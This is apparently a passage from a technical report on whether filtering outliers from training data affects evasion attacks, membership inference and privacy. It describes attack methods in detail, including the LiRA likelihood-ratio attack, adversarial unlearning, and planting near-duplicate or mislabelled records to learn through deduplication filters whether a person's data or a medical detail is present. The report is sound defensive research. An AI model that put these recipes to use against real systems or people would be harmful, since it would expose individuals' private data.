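A trusted set may be more promising, provided it isn't just a small random sample, which would miss many of the rare examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that a filter might be able to separate poison from minority records if the trusted set has enough clean examples from every group. To build such a set, a developer has to know which groups exist, find enough members of each and make sure none of them are planted. The first step may be impossible for subpopulations that nobody has named.

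## Does outlier removal make a model easier to fool at test time?

Deleting rare examples lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. It may also affect evasion, in which an attacker fools a trained model with slightly altered inputs. Duddu and colleagues list evasion among the risks that outlier removal reduces, but the evidence they cite concerns a different defence. The few experiments on outlier removal itself suggest that it can make evasion easier or harder, depending on which records the filter deletes and how the developer trains the model.

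### Filtering training data is not the same as rejecting inputs

A developer can use an outlier score before or after training. Before training, a filter deletes unusual records, which changes the resulting model. After training, a detector rejects unusual inputs and leaves the model unchanged, so an attacker has to fool both the detector and the model. Filtering the training data adds no check at test time, so it can help against evasion only if the resulting model happens to be harder to fool.

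Duddu and colleagues' claim rests on work about detectors. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) reasoned that inputs altered to fool a model come from a different distribution than the training data, so a statistical test should be able to tell the two apart. They tried this on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical records. For most attacks, the test needed between 10 and 100 altered inputs to detect them reliably. It could detect that a batch contained altered inputs but could not identify which ones.

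Grosse and colleagues tried to catch individual altered inputs by giving the model an extra class and training it to put them there. This caught more than 80% of them on two of the three datasets. On the third it caught few, but the attacker had to make changes 150% larger. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell slightly, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. They also tried simple outlier detectors based on distances and quartiles, which are closer to the filters in this report, and found that many could not handle data with so many features.

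These results did not hold against attackers who knew about the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt ten detectors, including both of Grosse and colleagues' methods, and defeated them all. The extra class caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but an attacker who took it into account succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. On CIFAR-10, even against an unaware attacker, this kind of detector had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of altered ones. The statistical test couldn't distinguish 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 images from genuine ones.

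Altered inputs may not be outliers. One of the ten detectors estimated how closely an input resembled the training data in the network's features. On CIFAR-10, the altered image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time. Another detector worked on MNIST only because the attacks had changed pixels at the edge of the digit images, which are almost always blank and which an attacker could leave unchanged.

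*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for doubt. Suppose a detector and a classifier together handle any change up to size $\varepsilon$, meaning that they accept and correctly label the original input, and either reject each altered version or label it correctly. They could then be turned into a classifier that needs no detector and resists any change up to $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered input, the new classifier would search all points within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that point's label. The original input is within range, so the search always succeeds. Any point it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so the label must be correct.

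The search is far too slow to use as a defence, but it can be used to check published claims. For 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known, so the claims were probably overstated. All this evidence only weakly supports the idea that detectors prevent evasion, and it doesn't cover deleting training records. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has too few factors to predict how outlier removal affects evasion.

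### The effect depends on which record is deleted

A simple classifier shows what deletion can do. It gives each input the label of the nearest training record, and all the records lie on a line. Class A has records at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and class B has records at 8, 9 and 10, so the boundary between them is at 6. The training set also contains an A mislabelled as B at 2.5 and a rare but correctly labelled A at 14.

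The table shows how far an attacker has to move three inputs to change the model's answer.

| Input and true class | Record deleted | Shift needed before | Shift needed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, class A | mislabelled B at 2.5 | just over 0.05 | just over 3.8 |
| 13.5, class A | rare A at 14 | just over 1.5 | none, already wrong |
| 10.5, class B | rare A at 14 | just over 1.5 | just over 4.5 |

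The input at 2.2 is closest to the A at 2, but once the attacker pushes it past 2.25, the mislabelled record is closer. If that record is deleted, the attacker has to push the input to 6. Deleting the rare A has mixed results. The nearest record to 13.5 is then the B at 10, so the model gets this input wrong even without an attack. But the input at 10.5 becomes safer, because the model no longer classifies any point to its right as A.

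Researchers usually measure resistance to evasion by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after the attacker has made the most harmful change allowed. The limit on that change is the attacker's budget. An input that the model gets wrong without an attack also counts as a failure.

Whether removing a rare record helps can depend on how strong an attack the developer tests. If the only inputs are those at 13.5 and 10.5, an attacker with a budget of 2 can flip both before the rare A is deleted, so robust accuracy is zero. After the deletion, 10.5 is safe and robust accuracy rises to 50%, although accuracy on unaltered inputs falls from 100% to 50%. With a budget of 1, the attacker can flip neither input before the deletion, so the same deletion lowers robust accuracy from 100% to 50%.

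A filter may also remove the wrong record and leave the more dangerous one in place. A nearest-neighbour filter would delete the rare A before the mislabelled record, because the rare A is 4 away from its nearest neighbour and the mislabelled record is only 0.5 away from its own. The sphere filter would also delete the rare A first, because the rare A is 9.2 from the average of its class and the mislabelled record is 4.9 from the average of class B. A filter that compared each record's label with the labels of nearby records would flag both.

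### False labels make a model easier to fool

Theory and experiments support the first row of the table well. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) studied models that fit every training label, including the false ones. Such models can still be accurate on ordinary test inputs, which is why researchers often call this overfitting benign. But when a model has learned a false label, an attacker can push nearby inputs towards the mislabelled example to get them misclassified.

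Sanyal and colleagues prove that a few false labels can be enough to endanger most of the data. In a simple case of their theorem, all the data lies in $k$ equally common clusters, each belonging to one class, and a share $\eta$ of the labels is flipped at random. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every cluster contains a false label if the number of training records, $m$, satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{k}{\eta} \ln\frac{k}{\delta} .$$

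An attacker can then fool the model on any input with a change no larger than the width of a cluster. With 100 clusters, 1% false labels and $\delta = 0.05$, this takes about 76,000 records, of which about 760 have false labels.

A filter would have to be very thorough to remove this danger. If it deleted 90% of the false labels, the remaining 76 would still fall in about 53 of the 100 clusters, assuming they were spread at random. Backdoor poisoning, by contrast, can fail even if the filter misses a few planted records.

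The experiments agree with the theory. Sanyal and colleagues took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 noisy copies, flipped some of the labels and trained a network until it fitted them all. In one version, error on ordinary test images stayed close to zero over a range of false-label rates, while error under attack rose sharply. On the full MNIST dataset, too, false labels increased error under attack much faster than ordinary error. Most of the altered images that fooled the network lay close to mislabelled training images in its feature space. Far fewer altered images fooled the network early in training, before it had learned the false labels.

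These experiments added false labels instead of filtering them out, but the comparison between noisier and cleaner training sets is a good reason to expect that deleting false labels would help. It wouldn't be enough, though. Sanyal and colleagues argue that networks are also vulnerable because they learn boundaries that are too simple, even from perfectly labelled data. The 100 classes in CIFAR-100 are grouped into broader categories, and a network trained on the narrow classes was harder to fool about the broad category than one trained on the broad categories directly. This suggests that labelling subpopulations separately can improve robustness without deleting any data.

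Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, extended the theorem to almost any distribution of data, but their version needs too many records to explain what happens in practice. For MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, it would need about $10^{784}$ training images, whereas the effect already appears with 50,000. They show that no general theorem could do much better without further assumptions, and suggest that the way neural networks learn spreads the influence of each false label. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), also a theoretical paper, finds that fitting noise can greatly increase a model's errors under attack, even if the true pattern in the data is robust.

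### Some false labels matter much more than others

A false label can endanger more inputs in a common group than in a rare one. Paleka and Sanyal analyse a dataset in which half of the data comes from a few common groups and the other half from many rare ones. If there were 10 common groups and 10,000 rare ones, each common group would contain 5% of the inputs and each rare one 0.005%. Ten false labels, one in each common group, could then endanger up to half of all inputs, while fifty in the rare groups could endanger at most 0.25%.

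Human mistakes seem to fall mostly in the tail. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each image was labelled by majority vote among three people. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and about 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. The wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 images had higher memorisation scores than average. A network that fitted all the human mistakes in CIFAR-10 was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while the same number of random mistakes clearly reduced robustness. On CIFAR-100, random mistakes also reduced robustness more than human ones did.

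Correcting ordinary human mistakes may therefore do little to prevent evasion, at least on CIFAR-10. Deleting labels flipped at random should do more, and Seedat and colleagues found these the easiest to detect. Sanyal and colleagues warn that an attacker who planted such labels could make a model easy to fool without lowering its test accuracy, so the developer might not notice. A poisoning filter that caught these labels would also help against evasion.

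The attacker wouldn't need to choose carefully which labels to falsify. Paleka and Sanyal prove that flipping labels at random can do damage of the same order as flipping the worst possible choice of records, if the training set is somewhat larger and the attacker can make changes twice as big at test time.

### Rare examples in adversarial training

Genuine rare records are harder to assess, because most of the evidence comes from adversarial training. In this method, the training algorithm alters each record to raise the loss as much as the budget allows, then adjusts the model to get the altered record right:

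$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big) .$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are a training input and its label, $\delta$ is the change to the input, $\varepsilon$ is the budget and $L$ is the loss. The model has to classify a whole region around each training input correctly, which is difficult if the input lies close to examples of another class.

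Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, explain why this affects unusual records most. In their simplified model, a record's influence on the parameters depends mainly on $1 - \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the record's distance from the boundary on the correct side and $\sigma$ converts that distance into a probability. An attack of size 1 reduces $d$ by 1. This raises $1 - \sigma(d)$ from 0.007 to a still negligible 0.018 for an easy record at distance 5, but from 0.38 to 0.62 for a hard record at distance 0.5. Adversarial training therefore increases the influence of the records already hardest to fit.

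Adversarial training sometimes fails to fit outliers. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and found that an adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. About 8,000 of the random labels must have been false, so the network still learned most of them. On CIFAR-10, the training images that such a network failed to fit had unusually high memorisation scores, and some were correctly labelled pictures of rare kinds. The network also misclassified similar test images that an ordinary network got right. In these cases adversarial training works a little like an outlier filter, with a similar loss of accuracy.

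With longer training or a larger network, the model may still fit the rare records. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, trained two networks on CIFAR-100 until they fitted nearly all the training images. They classed an image as atypical if its memorisation score was above 0.15, and about 40% of the training set qualified. A single atypical example was often enough to teach a network to recognise similar test images, and accuracy on those test images rose to about 40% as the networks learned the atypical ones. But robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, stayed at about 10% on the same test images throughout.

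Training on the atypical images also made the networks worse on typical ones. Xu and colleagues trained one of the networks twice, once with all the atypical images and once with none, and tested it each time on typical images only.

| Atypical training images | Accuracy on typical test images | Robust accuracy on typical test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 52% |
| All | 85% | 44% |

Xu and colleagues trace the harm to images that look like members of another class, such as a plate that closely resembles an apple. A network that learns to call anything like that image a plate will have trouble with apples. Similarly, the input at 10.5 in the earlier example became safer when the rare record from the other class was removed. But the table leaves out atypical test images, and the model would lose much of its ordinary accuracy on those if the developer deleted everything like them from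 the training set.

### What happens when a developer removes the hardest records?

Lee and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They scored each CIFAR-10 training image by how often the model misclassified it during training, removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest, and adversarially trained on the rest. Their results cover the whole test set.

| Images removed | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
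|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2.5. As in the earlier example, the model became less accurate on some unusual inputs and harder to fool on others. The benefit shrank when Lee and colleagues used a smaller budget. Robust accuracy improved until they had removed about 20% of the training set, then began to fall. They consider it impractical to find the best cut-off in advance, because it varies with the budget and probably with the dataset.

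Other experiments in the paper suggest why the model could do without these images. A model trained without the 5,000 hardest images got none of them right under attack, whereas one trained on them could get up to 100% right, apparently by memorising them individually. Replacing their labels with random ones barely changed robust accuracy on the test set. When Lee and colleagues trained only on the 10,000 hardest images, ordinary training reached 77.6% accuracy, but adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of just 8.7%, worse than guessing among ten classes.

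They also offer a theoretical explanation, in which learning more hard examples always reduces robust accuracy. But it assumes that hard examples contain no features that remain predictive under attack, which nearly assumes the conclusion. The decline beyond 20% shows that real data doesn't fit this explanation so neatly.

The timing of the damage better supports Lee and colleagues' account. Adversarial training often suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training set but falls on the test set. In their experiments, the fall began just as the model started to fit the hard images. They cite Dong and colleagues, who found in 2021 that networks can memorise altered images with random labels and suggested that memorising labels may cause robust overfitting.

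Deletion may not be necessary to get this benefit. Lee and colleagues also tried keeping the hard images but softening their labels, so that the model was no longer trained to predict them with complete certainty. This improved robust accuracy about as much as deletion did, with only a slight loss of ordinary accuracy. Xu and colleagues designed a form of adversarial training that tries to avoid fitting the harmful atypical images while still fitting the others. It was about as robust as standard adversarial training stopped at its most robust point, and more accurate on unaltered images.

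These results don't show what happens to a model trained without adversarial training, which is how developers train most of the models that poisoning filters protect. There seems to be no published experiment that removes outliers, trains such a model and then measures how easy it is to fool. Lee and colleagues did train ordinary models on reduced data, but they report results only on unaltered images. The findings from adversarial training may not carry over to ordinary training, where Xu and colleagues found that atypical images did not hurt performance on typical ones.

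Such an experiment would be more informative if it measured the smallest change that fools the model on each input, rather than robust accuracy. At the perturbation sizes researchers normally use, an ordinary network already has almost no robust accuracy, so a filter could hardly lower it. It would also help to report results separately for common and rare inputs, and to compare the filter with random deletion.

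Research on data pruning, which removes training records to save computing time, doesn't provide the missing evidence. *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues, 2025) describes pruning for adversarial training as relatively unexplored. In addition, many pruning methods keep the records that score highest for difficulty or importance, which are often the ones an outlier filter would delete.

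### Robustness in small classes

A filter can also shrink classes that are already small. In the earlier example, it deleted 20 of the tail class's 50 records, and research on long-tailed data suggests that this would make the class easier to attack.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, were the first to study the problem systematically. They found that class imbalance lowers both ordinary and robust accuracy. Existing methods for long-tailed data improved ordinary accuracy fairly easily, but robust accuracy was harder to improve, and some apparent gains disappeared under stronger attacks. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, attribute the difficulty mainly to tail classes having few examples. They first train a model on a balanced sample of the data, then use it to guide the training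 of the final model. This makes the final model more robust on the tail classes.

An average over the test set can hide this kind of harm, just as it can hide a loss of ordinary accuracy. *TAET* (2025) proposes a separate measure, balanced robustness, because earlier work on long-tailed data largely neglected this problem.

More varied training data seems to make models harder to fool. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) found that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, made models considerably more robust on long-tailed data, and they attributed this to the greater diversity of examples. Augmentation combined with a loss function that corrects for class sizes improved robustness by 6.66% over an earlier method on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10.

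This is compatible with the benefit of removing hard images, because the two findings concern different records. Augmentation adds variations on images that the model can mostly learn, whereas Lee and colleagues removed images that it could only memorise. They also used the standard CIFAR-10, where every class starts with 5,000 images and can lose some without much harm. A tail class with 50 images may not be able to lose any, and the studies of long-tailed data did not test what happens when a filter deletes 20 of them.

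## Does removing the most exposed records protect privacy?

Outlier removal can also change whose records an attacker can identify by membership inference. The most exposed records tend to be unusual ones that the model has memorised, so a developer could measure how exposed each record is, delete the worst cases and train again. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) reports that doing this protected the deleted records but made some of the others much easier to identify.

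### The likelihood-ratio attack

They measured exposure with the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which researchers generally consider the strongest membership inference attack if the attacker can afford a lot of computing. The attacker needs the record in question, some data resembling the training data, and the ability to query the model. The attack has four steps:

1. Train many "shadow models" on random halves of the available data, so that about half of them include the record.
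2. Ask each shadow model for the probability $p$ that it gives to the record's label, and convert it to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This stretches out the values near 0 and 1, so that the results roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the results from models trained with the record, and another to those from models trained without it.
4. Query the target model in the same way, and calculate how much likelier its answer is under one distribution than under the other.

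The result is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})} ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distribution. The attacker calls the record a member of the training set if $\Lambda$ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose models trained with the cockpit photograph are typically 95% confident that it shows an airplane, and models trained without it are typically 20% confident. These convert to $\phi$ values of 2.9 and −1.4. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and the target model is 90% confident, $\Lambda$ is about 460, which is strong evidence that the photograph was in the training set. For an ordinary side view, the typical confidences might be 99% with the photograph and 98% without it. If the target model is 99% confident,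 $\Lambda$ is about 1.3, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

The threshold determines how often the attacker is wrong. Researchers usually set it to allow very few false positives (non-members that the attack flags as members) and report the true-positive rate, which is the share of members it finds. Average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an attacker has records for 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in a hospital's training set. One attack finds 1.5% of members and wrongly flags 0.01% of non-members, so it flags 15 patients and about 10 other people. Another finds 20% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members, so it flags 200 patients and 9,900 other people. The second attack is more accurate on an even mix of members and non-members, but the attacker has reason to believe only the first, because about 60% of the people it flags are patients, compared with about 2% for the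 second.

### The Privacy Onion Effect

Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and recorded how often the LiRA attack correctly identified whether each image had been used to train a model. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images, which were mostly atypical and sometimes mislabelled, and repeated the procedure on the remaining 45,000. The new models were at most two percentage points less accurate.

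The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The last column converts them into numbers of images for an average model, which trains on half the available data.

| Models | Images attacked | Members found | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | All 50,000 | 1.5% | 375 of 25,000 |
| Before removal | The 45,000 least exposed | 0.1% | about 23 of 22,500 |
| After removal | The same 45,000 | 0.6% | 135 of 22,500 |

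Removal cut the true-positive rate from 1.5% to 0.6%. If exposure were a fixed property of each record, the rate would have fallen to 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues call this the Privacy Onion Effect, because removing one layer of exposed records exposes another. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100.

Removal improved privacy across the whole dataset, since the attack identified 135 images per model instead of 375. But the 45,000 images that stayed were about six times as exposed as before. If each image were a patient, a hospital that did this would have protected about 350 people and exposed about 110 others who had been safe. Those who stayed would still face a lower average risk than the original group did, but that wouldn't help the people newly exposed.

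The sixfold figure may be slightly too high. Carlini and colleagues set the threshold for the 0.1% result using all 50,000 images. If the exposed images produced most of the false positives, a threshold set on the other 45,000 could have been looser, and the attack would have found more of those 45,000 even without removing the exposed images.

### Other explanations

Carlini and colleagues tested several other explanations on CIFAR-10. One was that noise in the scores would make some images look more exposed the second time by chance. But when they computed the scores twice, from separate sets of 100,000 models, the correlation was 0.9998 and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same.

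Deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed ones, left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause either.

Perhaps a network can memorise only so much, and deleting some memorised images makes room for others. "The Privacy Onion Effect" tested this by replacing the 5,000 deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, which the network would also have to memorise. The remaining CIFAR-10 images were still just as exposed as when the deleted images were not replaced. Removing 5,275 near-duplicates from the dataset did not eliminate this increase in exposure either.

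Deleting the images more gradually did not help either. An experiment with 50 rounds, each of which deleted the 100 most exposed images and then remeasured exposure, had almost the same outcome as the single large deletion. More than 80% of the deleted images were the same in both.

Their explanation is that ordinary records become outliers once the more extreme ones are gone. They compare this to a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest records on either side. Suppose class A has records at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and class B has records at 8, 9 and 10. The boundary is at 6, halfway between 4 and 8. Deleting the record at 3 wouldn't move it, so the model reveals nothing about that record. But if the developer deletes the record at 4, the boundary moves to 5.5 and now depends on the record at 3. An attacker who knows the other records can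 then tell from the boundary whether 3 was in the data.

### Exposing a chosen record

Neural networks don't have support vectors, so Carlini and colleagues tested the idea directly. For each of several target images, they estimated which other images hid it best by checking how well LiRA identified it in models trained without each one. They then deleted the 25 images that hid the target best and retrained.

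They report the attacker's advantage, which is twice the attack's accuracy minus one. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attack that is always right.

| Ten target images | Advantage before | After deleting 25 chosen images |
|---|---|---|
| Most affected by the original removal | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Chosen at random | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Initially safe | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For the most affected images, deleting all 5,000 had raised the advantage to 0.80, so 25 well-chosen deletions caused more than half of that increase. The effect is therefore local, with a few similar images hiding each target. This also explains why the CIFAR-100 images made no difference, since they were too unlike the CIFAR-10 images to hide them. These figures don't use the threshold from the main experiment, so the effect isn't just a result of how that threshold was set.

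Near-duplicates make each other's presence in the training data especially hard to detect. If a dataset contains two similar cockpit photographs, leaving out either one changes the model very little, but once one is deleted, the model depends on the other. For the five images most affected by deduplication, deleting one or two copies raised the advantage by an average of 0.42.

### Repeated removal and other kinds of model

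When Hassanpour and colleagues deleted their three layers of exposed images, 5,000 at a time, the attack's success stayed about the same or fell slightly after each removal, with or without differentially private training. This fits the onion effect but is weaker evidence for it, because they used a simpler attack than LiRA and measured it by AUROC, here the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. AUROC averages over all records, so it can stay the same while a small group becomes much more exposed.

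The effect also occurs in language models. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) studied models trained on text containing email addresses. Removing some addresses and retraining caused the model to output others it had not output before. This lets an attacker recover the addresses themselves, which is worse than confirming that a known record was in the training data.

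Removing records doesn't always expose others, though. *Towards Understanding Data Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (Wang, 2023), an undergraduate dissertation, studied logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on small datasets. Deleting records sometimes exposed others, sometimes hid records that had been exposed, and sometimes did neither. Wang linked these changes to shifts in the boundary between the classes but found no reliable way to predict the outcome of a deletion.

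All these experiments removed records because they were exposed or contained personal information, whereas a poisoning filter removes records that look unusual. The two groups probably overlap. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that records far from their class centre, which a sphere filter would delete, are particularly vulnerable even in models that generalise well. But Wang found that outliers aren't always exposed, so the size of the onion effect after ordinary poison filtering is still unknown.

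### Membership inference in rare classes

If similar records hide each other, records from small classes should be easier to identify. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in the Long Tail* (Hu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with LiRA on versions of CIFAR-10 in which class sizes shrink steadily from the largest class, which always had 2,500 training images. The table shows the share of members found at a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%.

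| Largest class compared with smallest | Images in smallest class | Found in largest class | Found in smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | same as the others | 17.1% | 9.7% |
| 100 times as large | 25 | 0.5% | 29.7% |
| 500 times as large | 5 | 1.0% | 100% |

As the imbalance grew, the largest class became safer and the smallest much more exposed. In the most unbalanced dataset, LiRA could identify every training image from the smallest class, but the model classified only 3.5% of new images from that class correctly.

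However, these figures exaggerate the gap. Hu and colleagues compared equal numbers of members and non-members, so the smallest class in the last row had only five non-members. With five non-members, an attack's false-positive rate can't be 0.1%, because a single mistake makes it 20%. The researchers seem to have set the threshold separately for each class, because in the class with 25 images the share of members found stayed at 29.7% for every false-positive rate from 2% down to 0.1%. At those rates, the attack couldn't wrongly flag any of the 25 non-members. Even a useless attack would, by chance, rank about 4% of members (one in 26) above all 25 non-members, and 17% (one in six) above all the non-members in a class with five.

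The attack's success rate on the undefended models was far above these chance levels, so their rare classes were exposed. For the dataset with the 25-image class, a false-positive rate of 5% gives a fairer comparison. At that rate, the attack found 45% of the smallest class and 8% of the largest, a ratio of between five and six rather than the 63 implied by the table.

Better accuracy on rare classes didn't stop the LiRA attack from finding their training images. When Hu and colleagues adapted a large pretrained model to the most unbalanced dataset, accuracy on the smallest class rose from 3.5% to more than 90%. Even with the adaptation method that leaked least, LiRA still found 54% of that class's training images. With a loss function that corrects for class size, accuracy rose to 43% and the attack still found nearly all of them.

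A filter that deletes 20 of a tail class's 50 records might therefore make the other 30 easier to identify. This is an inference, because Hu and colleagues built datasets of different sizes rather than filtering them. The effect would depend on which records the filter deleted.

### Does the effect matter for well-trained models?

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies overstated the danger of LiRA. Many of those studies attacked models that were far more confident on their training data than on new data. They also let the attacker set the threshold using the target model's own training records, and assumed that half of all candidates were members.

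Jebreel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with more varied image alterations and stronger regularisation, in some cases starting from a pretrained network. They estimated the attack's thresholds from shadow models alone, as a real attacker would have to. The last column gives the share of records labelled as members that were members, when 1% of candidates were members and the thresholds were set for a false-positive rate of 0.001%.

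| Training method | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Positive answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 10.3% | 95% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 67% |
| Less overfitting, pretrained | 97.0% | 0.5% | 49% |

This casts more doubt on the practical importance of the onion effect than on the evidence for it. Jebreel and colleagues didn't delete any records, so they didn't test whether removal still exposes other records in well-trained models. If exposure is much lower to begin with, a sixfold increase for those who remain affects fewer people. Even so, when only 1% of candidates are members, an attack that is right about half of those it identifies as members greatly narrows the search.

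Their results also make deletion look less attractive. Reducing overfitting cut the share of members found by nearly a factor of four and slightly improved accuracy. In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, deleting a tenth of the data cut that share by a factor of 2.5 and reduced accuracy somewhat. The comparison is rough because the models and false-positive rates differed. Reducing overfitting also avoids having to decide whose records to delete.

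A typical developer would also struggle to find the right records. Carlini and colleagues got almost identical lists each time because they averaged over 100,000 models. Jebreel and colleagues used 256 models per run, which still takes a lot of computation, and repeated the procedure 12 times, changing only the random seed. Any two runs shared an average of 4,157 of the 5,000 most exposed images, but all 12 shared only 2,633. The overall ranking was fairly stable, but the top was less so, with only 134 of the 500 most exposed images shared by all 12 runs. Someone who deleted the top of one list would miss many records that another run would have ranked just as high.

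### Deletion requests as an attack

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation can give people the right to have their data removed. Because of the onion effect, granting one person's request can expose another person. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by choosing which records to have deleted, an attack they call adversarial unlearning.

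The experiments simulated the deletions but not the full attack. A real attacker would have to train many models to find the records that hide the target, then get those records removed, even though most would belong to other people. An attacker could more easily contribute records resembling the target's and withdraw them later. The withdrawal would only return the target to its original exposure, but a privacy test run before then could have wrongly suggested that the target was safe.

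Ordinary deletion requests could harm privacy even without an attacker. If a company tells people how exposed they are, those most at risk may be the first to ask for their data to be removed, which is roughly the deletion that Carlini and colleagues tested. They conclude that a privacy audit applies only to the exact dataset used to train the model. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) makes the same point about the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on anonymisation, warning that a reassuring test result can stop being valid when the data changes.

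An attacker who can query the model both before and after a deletion has a further advantage. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), comparing the two versions often revealed more about the deleted record than an ordinary attack on the original model, especially if that model generalised well. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) uses the same comparison to infer whose data remains in the training set. The attacker first asks for some data to be deleted, supposedly to check that the developer complies, and then queries both models. A developer who filters the training data and retrains a model already in use would create a similar pair of models.

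### Filters that reveal who is in the data

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a filter can leak information even if the attacker never sees the earlier model. This happens when one record's presence determines whether the filter deletes another.

Deduplication, which most developers of large language models use, can reveal whether a record is in the training data. Suppose the filter deletes every copy of any picture that appears more than once, whatever the labels. An attacker who wants to know whether a certain airplane photograph is in the data plants a copy labelled "frog". The filter deletes both copies if the original is present. Otherwise, the planted copy survives and the model learns to label the picture "frog". The attacker can tell which happened by checking whether the model learned the false label.

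Some filters keep one image from each set of near-duplicates, which makes a single planted copy a less reliable test of whether the original is in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this problem by making eight altered copies that count as near-duplicates of the original but not of one another. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, each copy has a similarity of 0.9 to the original and 0.81 to every other copy. All eight survive if the original is absent, but if it is present, it links them into one set and the filter keeps only one image.

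They tested these attacks on 250 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. LiRA without planted copies found less than 3% of them under every filter.

| Filter | Planted copies | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| None (best earlier attack using planted records) | 8 | 6.3% |
| Deletes all copies | 1 | 98.0% |
| Keeps one exact copy | 1 | 40.9% |
| Keeps one near-copy | 8 | 90.4% |

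These targets were chosen at random, so the attack doesn't depend on the record being unusual, and it is the filter that creates the exposure. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because models memorise repeated text so readily that leaving it in would be worse.

Some defences against poisoning leak information in the same way. FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, reduces the influence of participants whose updates are too similar, since they may belong to one attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a face classifier with five participants, then added an attacker whose photographs showed mostly the same person as the target participant's. If the target was taking part, the defence reduced the influence of both the target and the attacker, and the model didn't improve on the attacker's photographs. By checking for this improvement, the attacker could tell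 whether the target was taking part with 85% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for a well-informed attacker who didn't exploit the defence. The experiment was small, with two targets and ten runs for each.

The same logic should apply in reverse to a nearest-neighbour outlier filter, which keeps records that have close neighbours. An attacker could plant a record in an empty region next to the target's likely position, so that the filter keeps the planted record only if the target is in the data. If the trained model has learned the planted record, the attacker would know that the target was present.

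Filtering can also allow attribute inference, in which an attacker learns an unknown detail of a known record. Debenedetti and colleagues describe an attack on a medical form in which the attacker knows every word but one, such as the name of a condition. For each possible condition, the attacker plants a set of text fragments with two marker phrases separated by text that overlaps with the form. The fragments are built so that deduplication deletes the overlapping text, and so joins the two markers, only for the correct condition. The attacker then checks which pair of markers the language model assigns the highest probability.

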